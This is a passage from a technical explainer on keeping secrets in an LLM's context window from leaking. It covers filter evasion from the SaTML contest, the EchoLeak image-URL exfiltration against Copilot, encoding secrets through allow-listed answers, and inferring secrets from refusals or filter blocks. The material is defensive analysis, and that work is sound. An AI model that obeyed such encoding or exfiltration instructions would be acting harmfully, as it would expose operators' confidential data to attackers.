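To test the output filter harder, the researchers ran it three times for 500 rounds, both alone and combined with the other defences. They reported no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Three runs of 5,000 attacks would produce that total, but two configurations with three runs each should have produced 30,000.

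### What the zero measured

The filter blocked replies that contained text from the system prompt, and the scoring program counted a leak only when such text appeared in a reply that reached the attacker. The filter had therefore already removed the replies that the scorer could count. If a filter searches for everything that the scorer searches for, the scorer will count zero leaks after 15,000 attacks or 15 million, whatever the attacker writes.

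The attacker also used the score as a guide. A reply that spelled a secret backwards would have scored 0.00, the same as a refusal, so the attacker had little reason to develop the attacks most likely to defeat the filter.

Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs miss paraphrases and indirect disclosures. An attacker could also evade the programs with base64, a standard way of rewriting data as letters and digits, or by having the model spell out a secret one character at a time. Deep and colleagues suggest adding a second check based on meaning, and warn that users must not be able to influence it. They did not test conversations of more than one message.

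The reported failures are much better evidence than the zero, because a scorer that misses leaks can make a defence appear to last longer than it did, but a reply that contains all three secrets is plainly a leak. The result for the combination without an output filter is harder to interpret. Its worst score was 0.10, and a single secret scores 0.30, so no reply in 5,000 attacks contained an exact copy of a secret, even though nothing checked the replies. This weakens the paper's claim that only output filtering works, although the scorer would have missed encoded secrets here too.

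Swept AI also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The paper recommends keeping AI systems that handle sensitive operations away from the public until tools like the company's own have validated their safeguards. An independent test with a scorer that could recognise encoded secrets would be more convincing.

The experiment supports a narrow guarantee for the grocer. A correctly written filter will stop the digits 4729 from appearing in an answer in the form the filter searches for, no matter what a customer types.

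### The 2024 capture-the-flag competition

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier contest, held at a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Teams tried to protect a random six-character secret in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama-2, and other teams tried to extract it. An attacking team had ten guesses against each defence and succeeded if it submitted the correct secret, so a leak counted even if the model had revealed the secret in encoded form.

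A defence could combine a prompt, a short Python program and a second language model that edited or blocked answers. Teams submitted 72 defences. Since a defence that refuses everything is secure but useless, the organisers checked that the model could still answer ordinary questions, and then accepted 44.

Attackers broke all 44 defences at least once, but only 5,461 of the 137,063 conversations, about 4%, led to a correct guess. About 15% of the successful conversations contained at least four messages from the attacker, a kind of attack that Deep and colleagues did not test.

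The three winning defences show how much effort exact matching can require. All three placed false secrets in the prompt as decoys. A team called Hestia wrote a program that removed the secret even if a character was missing or the capitalisation had changed. The program then put the whole answer into capitals, and a language model restored normal capitalisation, to hide which letters in the secret were capitals. Another team, RSLLM, also scrambled capitalisation and removed secrets that the model spelled out letter by letter. WreckTheLine's program searched for the secret in base64 and two other encodings.

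Attackers responded with encodings that the programs didn't recognise. Some had the model describe each character separately, including whether it was a capital letter. Others had it replace each character with a repeated word, using the number of repetitions to indicate capitals. In one conversation that got past Hestia's defence, the model gave the secret as six numerical character codes.

The winners relied little on model judges. RSLLM used one to look for unexpected formats but expected attackers to adapt to it. Hestia limited its second model to restoring capital letters because the model made unwanted changes when given more complicated instructions, and WreckTheLine did not use one.

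Hestia also noticed that six of the seven best defences protected Llama-2, although GPT-3.5 was better at following its instructions. GPT-3.5 was harder to persuade, but once persuaded, it could carry out elaborate encoding instructions. Llama-2 usually produced slightly altered copies of the secret, which were easier to catch. Both models are now old, and the rules limited the Python programs to 512 characters, so a modern defender could write a better filter. But a modern model can also follow more complicated encoding instructions.

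The grocer's task is harder than the competitors' in one respect. The competitors knew exactly which six characters to protect, but the grocer's hidden records include a staff rota, which an assistant could summarise in many different ways. Debenedetti and colleagues also expect filtering to be harder for larger pieces of information, such as other clients' data.

### The link format that Microsoft's filter missed

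A filter can also miss an unusual form of something it already blocks. In January 2025, the security group Aim Labs reported such a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) presents the group's findings. "Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to click on anything.

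Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes an attack in which the attacker sends an employee an email containing hidden instructions for Copilot. The instructions first have to get past a classifier that Microsoft uses to detect prompt injection. Copilot then includes private data in the web address of an image. When the employee's browser automatically loads the image, it sends the address, and the data in it, to a server.

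Microsoft had a filter to remove links and images that could send data out in this way. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation in which a link's address usually comes immediately after the link text. Reference-style Markdown puts a short label there instead and gives the address elsewhere in the document. Aim Labs found that the filter did not remove addresses written in reference style.

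The browser had its own allow-list of sites from which it could load images. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the researchers searched the permitted sites, particularly Microsoft's SharePoint and Teams, for a way around this list. They found a Teams service that could forward the request to another server, which let an attacker reach sites that the list blocked.

Microsoft had fixed the weakness by 11 June 2025 (Willison, 2025). The vulnerability record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists its severity as 9.3, or critical. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes a related weakness that appeared in 2026, in which a malicious link could make Copilot search the victim's data and put it in outgoing requests. Microsoft has fixed that one too, and ThaiCERT knew of no attacks outside the research demonstration.

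A pear supplier who hides instructions in record 5 could use the same method against the grocer. If the shop's web page displays images from the assistant's answers, the supplier can have the assistant put an encoded purchase price in an image address. An ordinary customer's browser would then send the price to the supplier when it loads the image, so he wouldn't need to see the answer himself. The grocer can prevent this by displaying answers as plain text, without images or clickable links.

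### Can a judge recognise every hidden meaning?

A model judge can recognise a price in any common language, but the judges that researchers have tested miss many things. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) tested two small filter models, Meta's Llama Guard 2 and Google's ShieldGemma, on 1,097 prompts designed to obtain harmful material. Llama Guard let through 34.37% of the prompts, and ShieldGemma let through 79.49%. Three other models then answered the prompts that had got through, and the same filters checked the answers. Llama Guard let through between 58.89% and 67.37% of the answers, depending on which model wrote them, and ShieldGemma let through between 83.49% and 89.91%.

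Llama Guard passed 88.06% of the prompts encoded with a Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The results for both filters show that simple encodings can help an attacker get text past a model that checks for meaning. However, both filters were built to detect harmful material, so the figures don't show how often a judge would miss a harmless but forbidden answer, such as the price of olive oil.

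A better judge would miss less, but Glukhov and colleagues proved that no judge can be perfect under certain assumptions. Their theorem covers rules about what an answer means, so a rule that forbids an answer must also forbid any encoded version that the recipient can decode. The theorem also assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, and that the user may know a code that the judge cannot decode.

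Suppose the grocer's judge permits "pears" and forbids "£4,729". Some reversible code turns "£4,729" into "pears", and the customer may have given that code to the assistant. The judge cannot tell from the word "pears" whether the assistant is recommending fruit or revealing the price, so a rule about meaning would have to forbid it. The same argument applies to every other permitted answer. If Σⁿ is the set of all texts up to *n* tokens long, then:

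$$P = \emptyset \quad \text{or} \quad P = \Sigma^n$$

The judge must block everything or permit everything. This is a worst case, because most customers who read "pears" have not agreed on a code with the assistant. The result rules out a perfect guarantee, but a judge may still catch most leaks. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) also note in *Position*, the conference version of the paper, that the strict result doesn't apply to filters that also examine the question. A judge that reads the question might notice the customer explaining the code.

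The researchers describe a second attack, called a mosaic prompt, which doesn't need a code. The attacker splits a forbidden request into harmless parts, asks for each part in a separate conversation, and puts the answers together. A competitor could ask for one digit of the purchase price at a time, and a filter that searches for 4729 would pass "4", "7", "2" and "9". The attack works if each part is permitted, the filter checks each conversation separately, and the attacker knows how the parts fit together.

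### Filters with less computing power than the model

Ball and colleagues reached a related conclusion without assuming that the attacker and the model share a secret code. Their proofs use time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. One such puzzle gives the solver a number *r* and a number *n* that is the product of two secret primes, *p* and *q*. The solution is:

$$s = r^{2^t} \bmod n = r^{\,2^t \bmod (p-1)(q-1)} \bmod n$$

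Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square *t* times in a row, starting from *r*, and cryptographers believe that extra computers can't speed this up. The person who made the puzzle knows *p* and *q* and can use the much smaller exponent on the right.

In the theorem about filtering questions, the attacker encrypts a forbidden request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. He then generates an innocent-looking question, using the puzzle and the encrypted request in place of the random numbers that would normally determine its wording. A specially constructed model can recover both from the wording, solve the puzzle and carry out the request. A filter that runs significantly faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and cannot distinguish the question from an innocent one.

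This proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that innocent questions are varied enough to hide one. It shows that some models would be impossible to protect this way, but not that the grocer's model is one of them. The assumption about speed is realistic, since most filter models are much smaller than the models they check. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) point out that a filter as powerful as the model would raise the question of how to make the filter itself trustworthy.

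Their theorem about filtering answers holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, provided that the filter still can't solve the puzzle in the time available. The theorem assumes that harm is very hard to recognise, and that only a slower process, such as the eventual consequences in the real world, can reveal it. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

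### Why a list of five names is different

Neither kind of proof applies to a list of permitted answers, because the list's rule concerns the text itself. The program only has to compare the answer with five names, and doesn't have to interpret what the customer will understand by "pears". Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when it is easy to tell which outputs are harmful. This is easy if the grocer counts any answer outside his list as harmful. A single fruit name is also too short to contain a time-lock puzzle.

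Glukhov and colleagues propose a similar method, in which the developer approves a set of complete answers in advance. The set has to be small enough for a person to check every entry. Some answers can be templates with blanks that ordinary software fills in, as the grocer's program does when it adds the price of pears. The researchers argue that an encrypted secret would be extremely unlikely to match an approved answer by chance.

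But an attacker who knows what is on the list doesn't have to rely on chance. The researchers themselves describe how to extract a secret through a filter that permits only two answers. The attacker tells the model to treat one answer as 0 and the other as 1, then asks for one binary digit of the secret in each conversation. The grocer's ten thousand possible prices require 14 binary digits, so 14 answers of "apples" or "pears" could reveal the purchase price if the assistant followed the instructions correctly every time. Each answer would pass the filter because it is the name of an allowed fruit, whatever the assistant's reason for choosing it.

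An allow-list also rejects many good answers. If a customer asks what to serve with blue cheese and the assistant replies "Ripe pears would be lovely", the filter blocks the reply because it contains more than the word "Pears". The grocer can ask the model to try again, but it may add a friendly remark again. Constrained decoding would limit the model to the five names while it writes.

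## Allowing only answers from a fixed list

An allow-list applied to a finished answer can only accept or reject it. Constrained decoding applies the list while the model is writing, so the assistant cannot add "would be lovely" after "Pears". *XGrammar-2* (2026) describes the technique as an extra step each time the software picks a token. The model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software then sets the score of each token that would break the rules to minus infinity, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one of the remaining tokens.

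Let *A* be the set of tokens that can continue an allowed answer. With *z* for the model's scores and *c* for the context window, as before, *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the new probabilities, in slightly different notation, as:

$$q(t \mid c) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{e^{z_t(c)}}{\sum_{v \in A} e^{z_v(c)}} & \text{if } t \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Constrained decoding sets the probability of the digits of £4,729 to exactly zero, whatever the customer has typed, whereas an instruction can only make them very improbable.

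### One choice in numbers

Suppose a customer has talked the assistant into revealing the purchase price of olive oil, and each fruit name is a single token. The probabilities for the first token might look like this:

| First token | Before the restriction | After the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| £ | 70% | 0% |
| Sorry | 20% | 0% |
| Oranges | 3% | 60% |
| Pears | 1.5% | 30% |
| Apples | 0.3% | 6% |
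| Bananas | 0.1% | 2% |
| Cherries | 0.1% | 2% |
| All others together | 5% | 0% |

The five fruit names had only 5% of the probability between them. The software divides each name's share by 0.05 so that the shares add up to 100%, a step called renormalising. Oranges are still twice as likely as pears. After drawing a name, the software allows only the token that ends the answer.

Models often split words into several tokens, so the software has to keep track of how much of an answer the model has already written. After "Or", for instance, it would permit only "anges". *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) names XGrammar, SynCode and Outlines as programs that do this for complicated grammars as well as short lists.

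Splitting words into tokens can also make constrained decoding favour an answer the model would rarely have written. Suppose "Or" has a probability of 4% and "Pears" has 1%, but the model would usually continue "Or" with "perhaps some carrots" and complete "Oranges" only one time in ten. Ignoring the other fruit, constrained decoding picks "Or" 80% of the time and then has to finish it as "Oranges". If the model wrote freely and only the allowed answers were counted, 71% of them would be "Pears". *Attention Meets Reachability* distinguishes the two calculations and notes that the second requires knowing how likely each token is to lead to an allowed answer.

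### What the guarantee covers

*Attention Meets Reachability* also contains a short proof that constrained decoding works. At every step, the text so far is the beginning of some allowed answer, so if the model finishes, it must have written an allowed answer. The proof depends on the software identifying the permitted tokens correctly, but not on the model's behaviour, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker controls the model completely.

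The guarantee doesn't make the answer true. If a customer asks who works on Saturdays, the assistant has to name a fruit, because the list contains nothing else. The grocer can reduce this problem by adding "Please ask our staff" to the list. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that when the permitted tokens had little probability before the restriction, as in the table, the restriction greatly changes how the model chooses among them. According to *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), constrained decoding controls form but not content, and it can suppress the reasoning that would have led to a correct answer. A developer can let the model reason freely in text that customers never see, then restrict only the final answer.

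Even with this guarantee, the answer can still depend on the hidden records. The model computes its scores from everything in the context window, including record 11, so the price can slightly affect which fruit it chooses.

### How much one answer can carry

A short list does limit how much an answer can reveal. Capacity is the most information, in bits, that one answer can carry, whatever the model does. If there are *N* possible answers, the capacity is log₂ *N*. Writing *S* for the secret and *Y* for the answer:

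$$I(S;Y) \le H(Y) \le \log_2 N$$

The first term is the information that the answer gives about the secret. It cannot exceed the uncertainty about the answer, *H(Y)*, which is greatest when all *N* answers are equally likely. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) uses the same limit to calculate how many queries an attacker needs to reconstruct part of a commercial model, dividing the total information the attacker wants by the most that one query can yield.

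The grocer's purchase price has ten thousand possible values, so learning it takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. A series of *k* answers from a list of *N* can distinguish at most *Nᵏ* prices, so an attacker who wants to be certain of the price needs *Nᵏ* to be at least 10,000.

| What the assistant may answer | Possible answers | Capacity in bits | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 14 |
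| One of five fruit names | 5 | 2.32 | 6 |
| Any set of the five, sorted by software | 32 | 5 | 3 |
| Any list of different fruits, in any order | 326 | 8.35 | 2 |

The 326 possible answers are the empty list, five lists of one fruit, 20 of two, 60 of three, 120 of four and 120 of five. "Apples, pears" and "pears, apples" count as different answers because the model can use the order to convey information. If ordinary software alphabetizes every list before showing it to the customer, only the choice of fruits can convey information, and the number of possible answers falls to 2⁵, or 32. Sorting by shelf price would work equally well and be more useful to customers.

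To see how six fruit names can carry a price, let apples, bananas, cherries, oranges and pears stand for the digits 0 to 4, and write the price in base five. The number 4,729 becomes 122404:

$$4729 = 1\cdot 5^5 + 2\cdot 5^4 + 2\cdot 5^3 + 4\cdot 5^2 + 0\cdot 5 + 4$$

The answers would be bananas, cherries, cherries, pears, apples and pears. The first answer alone would narrow the price to between £3,125 and £6,249, which could help someone negotiating a bulk order.

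These figures are upper bounds for a model that follows the attacker's instructions. A real model might refuse, stop following the code or get the arithmetic wrong, and an assistant that is only recommending fruit may reveal almost nothing about the price. The bound is useful because the grocer doesn't have to know which of these will happen, but he must count everything the customer can observe, including delays. A refusal adds a sixth possible answer to the five fruit names. The attacker would still need six replies, since five replies allow only 6⁵, or 7,776, combinations.

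### Small leaks over many questions

Most answers leak far less than their capacity, but an attacker can ask many questions. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, calculated how many questions an attacker needs at a given rate of leakage. For a secret with *K* equally likely values, an accepted failure rate ε, and *I* bits of information about the secret in each answer, the minimum is:

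$$n \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I}$$

An attacker who wants a 90% chance of getting the grocer's price right therefore needs at least 1,096 questions if each answer leaks only a hundredth of a bit. For example, the assistant might recommend oranges 66% of the time when the oil costs more than £5,000 and 54% of the time when it costs less. One answer would then reveal about a hundredth of a bit about whether the price is above £5,000, and the attacker would need other questions to narrow it down.

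A limit on questions is therefore much more effective when each answer leaks little. At 20 questions a day, collecting 1,096 answers takes 55 days. But the same limit is useless against a cooperating model that can answer yes or no, because 14 answers are enough and they can be collected in one day.

Kaneko and Baldwin tested the relationship on seven models that answered in free text. Attackers tried to extract system prompts, get past safety rules or recover text that a model had been made to forget. When the attackers adapted their questions to earlier answers, doubling the leakage roughly halved the number of questions they needed. They needed about a thousand questions when they saw only the answers, about a hundred when they also saw the tokens' scores, and a few dozen when they saw the model's reasoning. If the grocer lets the model reason before it picks a fruit, he should hide that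 reasoning from customers.

### Three systems that pass small answers

Developers have used short lists mainly against indirect prompt injection in agents, which are models that can act by calling software tools. An agent may have to read emails, reviews or web pages written by strangers. One defence uses an isolated model that reads the outside text but cannot act, and a privileged model that chooses the actions without reading that text. If nothing passes from the isolated model to the privileged one, the agent is safe but can't make decisions that depend on the text. Three systems solve this by letting the isolated model pass on only small answers of a fixed type.

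*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which keeps outside text in named variables and shows the privileged model only the names. To check whether an email contains a meeting request, the privileged model queries an isolated model, and constrained decoding restricts the answer to yes or no. FIDES ranks answer types by how much information they can carry. A Boolean (true or false) ranks lowest, then a choice from a list (an enumeration), then free text, which has no fixed limit. The developer can permit a sensitive action after a Boolean answer from an untrusted email, because the email's author has influenced only one bit, and forbid it after free text.

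*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an isolated model can return only whole numbers, decimal numbers, Booleans and choices from a list the developer has approved. For each product review, for instance, a shopping agent receives two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The isolated model can return several values at once, but the system limits how many because a long enough series of numbers could spell out a hostile instruction.

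*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that browse websites. The software replaces reviews, comments and other untrusted parts of a page with placeholders. The agent can ask an isolated model about a placeholder and choose the answer's type, which may also be a date. It can ask at most five questions about each placeholder per task, and an enumeration can have at most ten options.

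| System and task | Tasks completed without defence | Tasks completed with defence | Successful attacks without defence | Successful attacks with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, office, travel, banking and chat tasks | 84.3% | 50.0% | 152 attacks | None |
| Type-directed separation, shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Type-directed separation, arranging meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
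| Type-directed separation, fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |
| Content masking, tasks on GitLab | 100% | 100% | 17% | 0% |

The columns for completed tasks show results without attacks. The FIDES percentages are simple averages over four simulated environments, using GPT-4o. GitLab is a website for software projects.

Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the version of FIDES they tested because they considered it unnecessary for most of the tasks, so their result doesn't test the effect of restricting answers. FIDES stopped the attacks by checking security labels before each action. Many of the tasks it failed to complete were ones the rules were supposed to block, such as reading an untrusted file and then making the payment it requested. Even with those checks switched off, FIDES completed 23.7 percentage points fewer tasks than an ordinary agent when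 both used GPT-4o, but only 6.3 points fewer when both used o1, a model trained to reason.

The other two systems show that how much performance an agent loses depends on how well restricted answers can express what it needs to know. Meeting times fit neatly into a list of one-hour slots, so the scheduling agent lost no performance. A bug report loses much of its meaning when the isolated model reduces it to a category, some file numbers and some line numbers, and the agent fixed about a third fewer bugs. Jacob and colleagues also had to test extensively to find a suitable set of fields for the bug reports.

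Content masking made tasks 1.05 to 1.84 times as expensive on ten websites that Nikolić and colleagues built to test it, but agents completed no fewer tasks. In a wider test with 41 kinds of task on GitLab, agents declared four kinds unsolvable, all of which required text from untrusted parts of the page, such as the names of a project's main contributors.

### Keeping instructions out and keeping secrets in

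The zeros in the table mostly concern attempts to get hostile instructions to the privileged model. A whole number such as 4,729 can't contain an instruction, so Jacob and colleagues are right to treat whole numbers as safe for their purpose. The grocer, however, needs to keep that number secret because it is the purchase price. A rule limiting the assistant to one whole number per answer would block a supplier's instructions, but a customer could still learn the price from a single answer.

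The limits on content masking show the same difference. Five questions with ten options each can't convey most hostile instructions, but four such questions can reveal a four-digit price, one digit at a time. Nikolić and colleagues chose these limits to control what flows from a web page to the agent, so this isn't a flaw in their system. But a developer who copied the limits to protect a secret would let far too much information through, because every leaked bit narrows down what the secret could be, even though a few bits are usually harmless as instructions.

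Separating the models can also protect secrets. In the meeting test, the attacker tried to get private details from the user's calendar. The isolated model read the attacker's emails but had no access to the calendar, while the privileged model had access to the calendar but received only a list of times. The grocer's assistant lacks this separation because the customer's question and the purchase price are in the same context window. The grocer could have one model read the question and choose from a short list of requests, such as "fruit for a salad". A second model, with access to the records, would receive only that choice. A customer could no longer explain a code to the model that has read the price, although the price could still influence its recommendations.

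FIDES protects secrets mainly with labels that record who may read each piece of data. When the system combines two pieces, only people who may read both can read the result. If customers may read record 5 but only the grocer may read record 11, then only the grocer may read a text based on both. A developer can make an exception for a Boolean because it reveals at most one bit, but someone then has to count the bits that leave the system this way.

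Even without exceptions, the guarantee is weaker than noninterference. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which covers direct copying of data but not what an observer can infer from which actions the agent takes or when it takes them. Suppose the grocer's agent places a public order with a second oil supplier whenever the current purchase price exceeds £4,500. The order need not contain secret data, but anyone who sees it and knows the rule learns something about the price. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid an agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading something confidential.

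### Three ways around a short list

Restricting answers to a fixed list does not stop an attacker who only needs the model to choose a wrong answer from that list. The pear supplier could write a description that makes the assistant recommend pears for every salad, and constrained decoding would allow it because pears are on the list. Jacob and colleagues state that their method does not prevent this kind of deception. Nikolić and colleagues looked for examples by assuming that an attacker could make the isolated model give any answer of the right type. In one, a user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a particular project. The agent asks the isolated model whether each hidden project name is the right one, and a false "yes" leads it to invite the colleague to the attacker's project.

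Some precautions make such manipulation harder. Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent takes the median of the review scores, so a single dishonest review has little effect. Nikolić and colleagues suggest checking all the candidates at once and treating more than one "yes" as a sign of tampering.

A free-text field undoes most of the benefit of a short list. If the grocer lets the assistant add a reason of up to 20 characters to each recommendation, using 26 letters and the space, a 20-character reason can carry about 95 bits, enough for seven purchase prices. *Decode-Time Grammars* offers a way to spot such fields by adding up the logarithm of the number of permitted tokens at each step. Fixed text adds nothing because it can continue in only one way. A single unrestricted token from a vocabulary of 100,000 adds 16.6 bits, more than the whole price. On GitLab, content masking allows free text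 for tasks that are otherwise unsolvable, but only after a person has approved it. With this option, the agents completed as many tasks as undefended agents did. The approval works only if the person notices anything hostile in the text, and someone checking the grocer's answers would also have to notice information hidden in code.

The third problem arises when the software reveals the tokens' scores or probabilities as well as the answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures of simple coloured objects and asked yes-or-no questions about them. They trained small programs to guess other facts about the picture from the scores for the first token of the answer. With only the two highest-ranked scores from Qwen3-VL-8B, a program identified the object's colour 14% of the time, barely above the 12% expected by chance. With the 20 highest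 scores, as many as some commercial services reveal, accuracy rose to as much as 48%. Some questions had mentioned the colour, but the scores also helped predict details that the questions had not mentioned. Facts about other objects in the picture were much harder to recover from 20 scores.

A probability printed to four decimal places can take 10,001 values, so in principle one such number could encode the entire purchase price alongside the answer "pears". Showing fewer probabilities may not be enough if customers can adjust the scores. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an interface that shows only the most likely token's probability but lets users raise the scores of other tokens. Users can calculate a token's original probability by finding how much they must raise its score before the model selects it. The grocer should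 therefore show customers only the chosen fruit and not let them adjust the scores.

### Answering by record number

Ordinary software can add the shelf price to a fruit name the model has chosen. The grocer can restrict the model further by having it return only a record number. The software then looks up the record, checks that its label is "fruit", and prints the stored name and price. If the model returns 5, the customer sees "Pears, £2.40 a kilo". If it returns 11, the software finds the label "purchasing" and prints nothing from the record.

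In Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent, the isolated model returns a file's number and software converts it into the file's name, so an attacker can't put an instruction where the name should be. In FIDES, the privileged model can pass on the name of a variable, and software replaces the name with the variable's stored contents when it calls a tool.

This method is safer for the grocer than letting the model write the answer, because the model cannot misquote the price of pears, offer a discount or add a link. Constrained decoding can restrict the model to the numbers 1 to 5, but the software should still check the label in case the list is out of date or a programmer has made a mistake. The check also works when the grocer adds plums as record 13, provided he labels them correctly and updates the list.

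If the software prints "not permitted" for record 11 and "no such record" for number 40, a customer who can influence the model's choice can find out which hidden records exist. Printing the same message for both, such as "Please ask our staff", prevents this. If the assistant returns several numbers, the software should remove duplicates and sort them, which keeps the capacity at 5 bits.

But the model still chooses the numbers after reading record 11. If it returned 2, 3, 3, 5, 1 and 5 in six separate answers, every record would pass the label check. Subtracting one from each number gives 122404, which is £4,729 written in base five.

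## How an answer that obeys the rule can still leak

The assistant has to follow a code from an attacker to spell out a price in record numbers, but other leaks can happen without one. The assistant can follow every instruction and quote nothing from record 11, but still behave slightly differently because the record is in its context window. An observer can learn something about the purchase price from a refusal, a number that never appears, a longer reply or a short delay.

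### A refusal can confirm a guess

Suppose a customer asks whether the shop pays £3,000 a pallet for olive oil, and the assistant says no. It also says no to £4,000. When the customer tries £4,729, the assistant replies that it can't discuss purchase prices, so the customer now knows that the shop pays £4,729.

Serpa and colleagues observed this kind of behaviour during NEVAN, their campaign to extract a 16-character code from hundreds of models. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a model from Xiaomi, had never revealed the code, so they looked for clues in the way it refused. They asked it to repeat a list of random three-character strings, and in some trials they added the first three characters of the code to the list. They then ran the same test on two other models, with 20 trials of each kind:

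| Model | Refusals, random strings only | Refusals, fragment added | Refusals, fragment added in lower case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 |

NEVAN's system prompt told the models never to confirm or deny a guess, but two of the three refused in ways that revealed whether a guess was right. MiMo sometimes explained that one item overlapped with something confidential, or repeated the list without that item. DeepSeek gave no reason, but the refusals alone were enough to tell the real fragment from random strings.

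In an idealised version of the attack, the model refuses exactly when the next character of the code belongs to a set that the attacker names. Each reply then halves the possibilities. There are 62 letters and digits, counting capitals separately, and 2⁶ is 64, so six questions are enough for one character. The whole code takes at most:

$$16 \times \lceil \log_2 62 \rceil = 16 \times 6 = 96 \text{ questions}$$

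The grocer's four-digit price would take at most 14, the same number as with yes-or-no answers.

A less reliable signal would only slow the attacker down. If the model refused 40% of the time when the character was in the set, and never otherwise, the attacker could ask each question up to 20 times. The chance of missing a "yes" would be 0.6²⁰, or about 0.004%, and the chance of any mistake in the whole code would be below 0.4%. The attack would take at most 1,920 questions, including repeats.

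Serpa and colleagues tested one fragment that they already knew and did not run such a search. They describe the result as an observed case that needs a proper study. An attacker who knew nothing about the code would have 238,328 possible three-character strings to try, although many of them fit in one list.

As with record numbers, ordinary software can hide whether the guess is right by giving every question about purchasing the same reply. The software must choose that reply without reading record 11.

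### A filter can confirm a guess too

Suppose the grocer's output filter blocks any answer that contains 4729. A customer asks what 4,728 kilos of apples would cost, and the assistant repeats the quantity and gives a total. When the customer asks about 4,729 kilos, the filter blocks the answer. The customer can infer that the number triggered the block, since both questions were about fruit.

Trying one number at a time could take ten thousand questions. If the assistant will price 100 quantities in one answer, the customer needs at most 100 answers to find the group that triggers the filter, and seven more to find the number within it.

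This leak comes from the filter, not the model. It would continue even if the grocer stopped giving the model record 11, as long as the price stayed on the filter's deny-list.

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues described the general form of this attack in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023). They studied filters that stop a language model from repeating its training data word for word. If such a filter is perfect, any passage the model outputs cannot have been in the training data.

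Proving that a passage was in the data is harder, because the attacker has to show that the model would have written the passage if the filter hadn't suppressed it. If users can switch the filter off, the attacker can compare the model's output with and without it. If the filter is always on, the attacker can fill the prompt with repetitions of the passage, so that any capable model would continue the pattern. If the model breaks the pattern, the filter almost certainly suppressed the passage.

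The researchers tried this on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with an optional filter. They sampled changes that programmers had made to a popular software project over several years and tested whether Copilot could reproduce them with the filter on. It reproduced every sampled change made after October 2021, which suggested that its training data ended around then.

In a simulation, the researchers also added 1,000 private cryptographic keys to the list of forbidden text in a filter attached to GPT-Neo, a family of open models. By testing one possible token after another, they recovered about 90% of the keys, using around 340,000 queries on average. The models had not been trained on those keys, so the leak came from the filter.

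Deep and colleagues' output filter withstood every attack they counted. They list the consistency of such filters as a strength, because the same reply always gets the same decision. That consistency also helps an attacker, who needs to test each guess only once.

Some filters compare each question with earlier questions from all users to catch an attacker who spreads attempts over several accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that these filters can reveal what other people have asked. They simulated users submitting 1,000 images to an image classifier, then submitted the same images again along with 1,000 new ones. The filter rejected all the repeated images and none of the new ones. A competitor could use a similar filter at the grocer's to learn whether another restaurant had asked about bulk oil.

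A filter leaks nothing about the price if its decisions don't depend on the price. The grocer could use an allow-list of fruit names or block every four-digit number, though the second option would also block legitimate quantities, such as 1,000 kilos of apples.

### Numbers that a model avoids

A model can also reveal a number by avoiding it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) asked whether a secret in the context window changes a model's answers to harmless, unrelated requests, and whether an attacker can infer the secret from those changes.

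The attack is defined as a game. A challenger places hidden information in the model's context window. The attacker sends *k* permitted questions, reads the answers, and guesses whether a statement about the hidden information, such as "the price is above £5,000", is true. The attacker sees only the text of the answers, not the token probabilities.

Before the game, the attacker practises on the same public model with invented secrets, and so learns how the answers differ when the statement is true (*b* = 1) and when it is false (*b* = 0). If *pᵢ* is a question and *rᵢ* the answer to it, the best guess is the value of *b* that makes all the answers together most probable:

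$$\hat{b} = \arg\max_{b \in \{0,1\}} \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(r_i \mid p_i, b)$$

To recover a number, the researchers used the same approach with ten possible values for each digit. They tested eight models, two each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They put a random number one, two, four or eight digits long in the system prompt and told the model never to reveal, hint at or encode it. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number.

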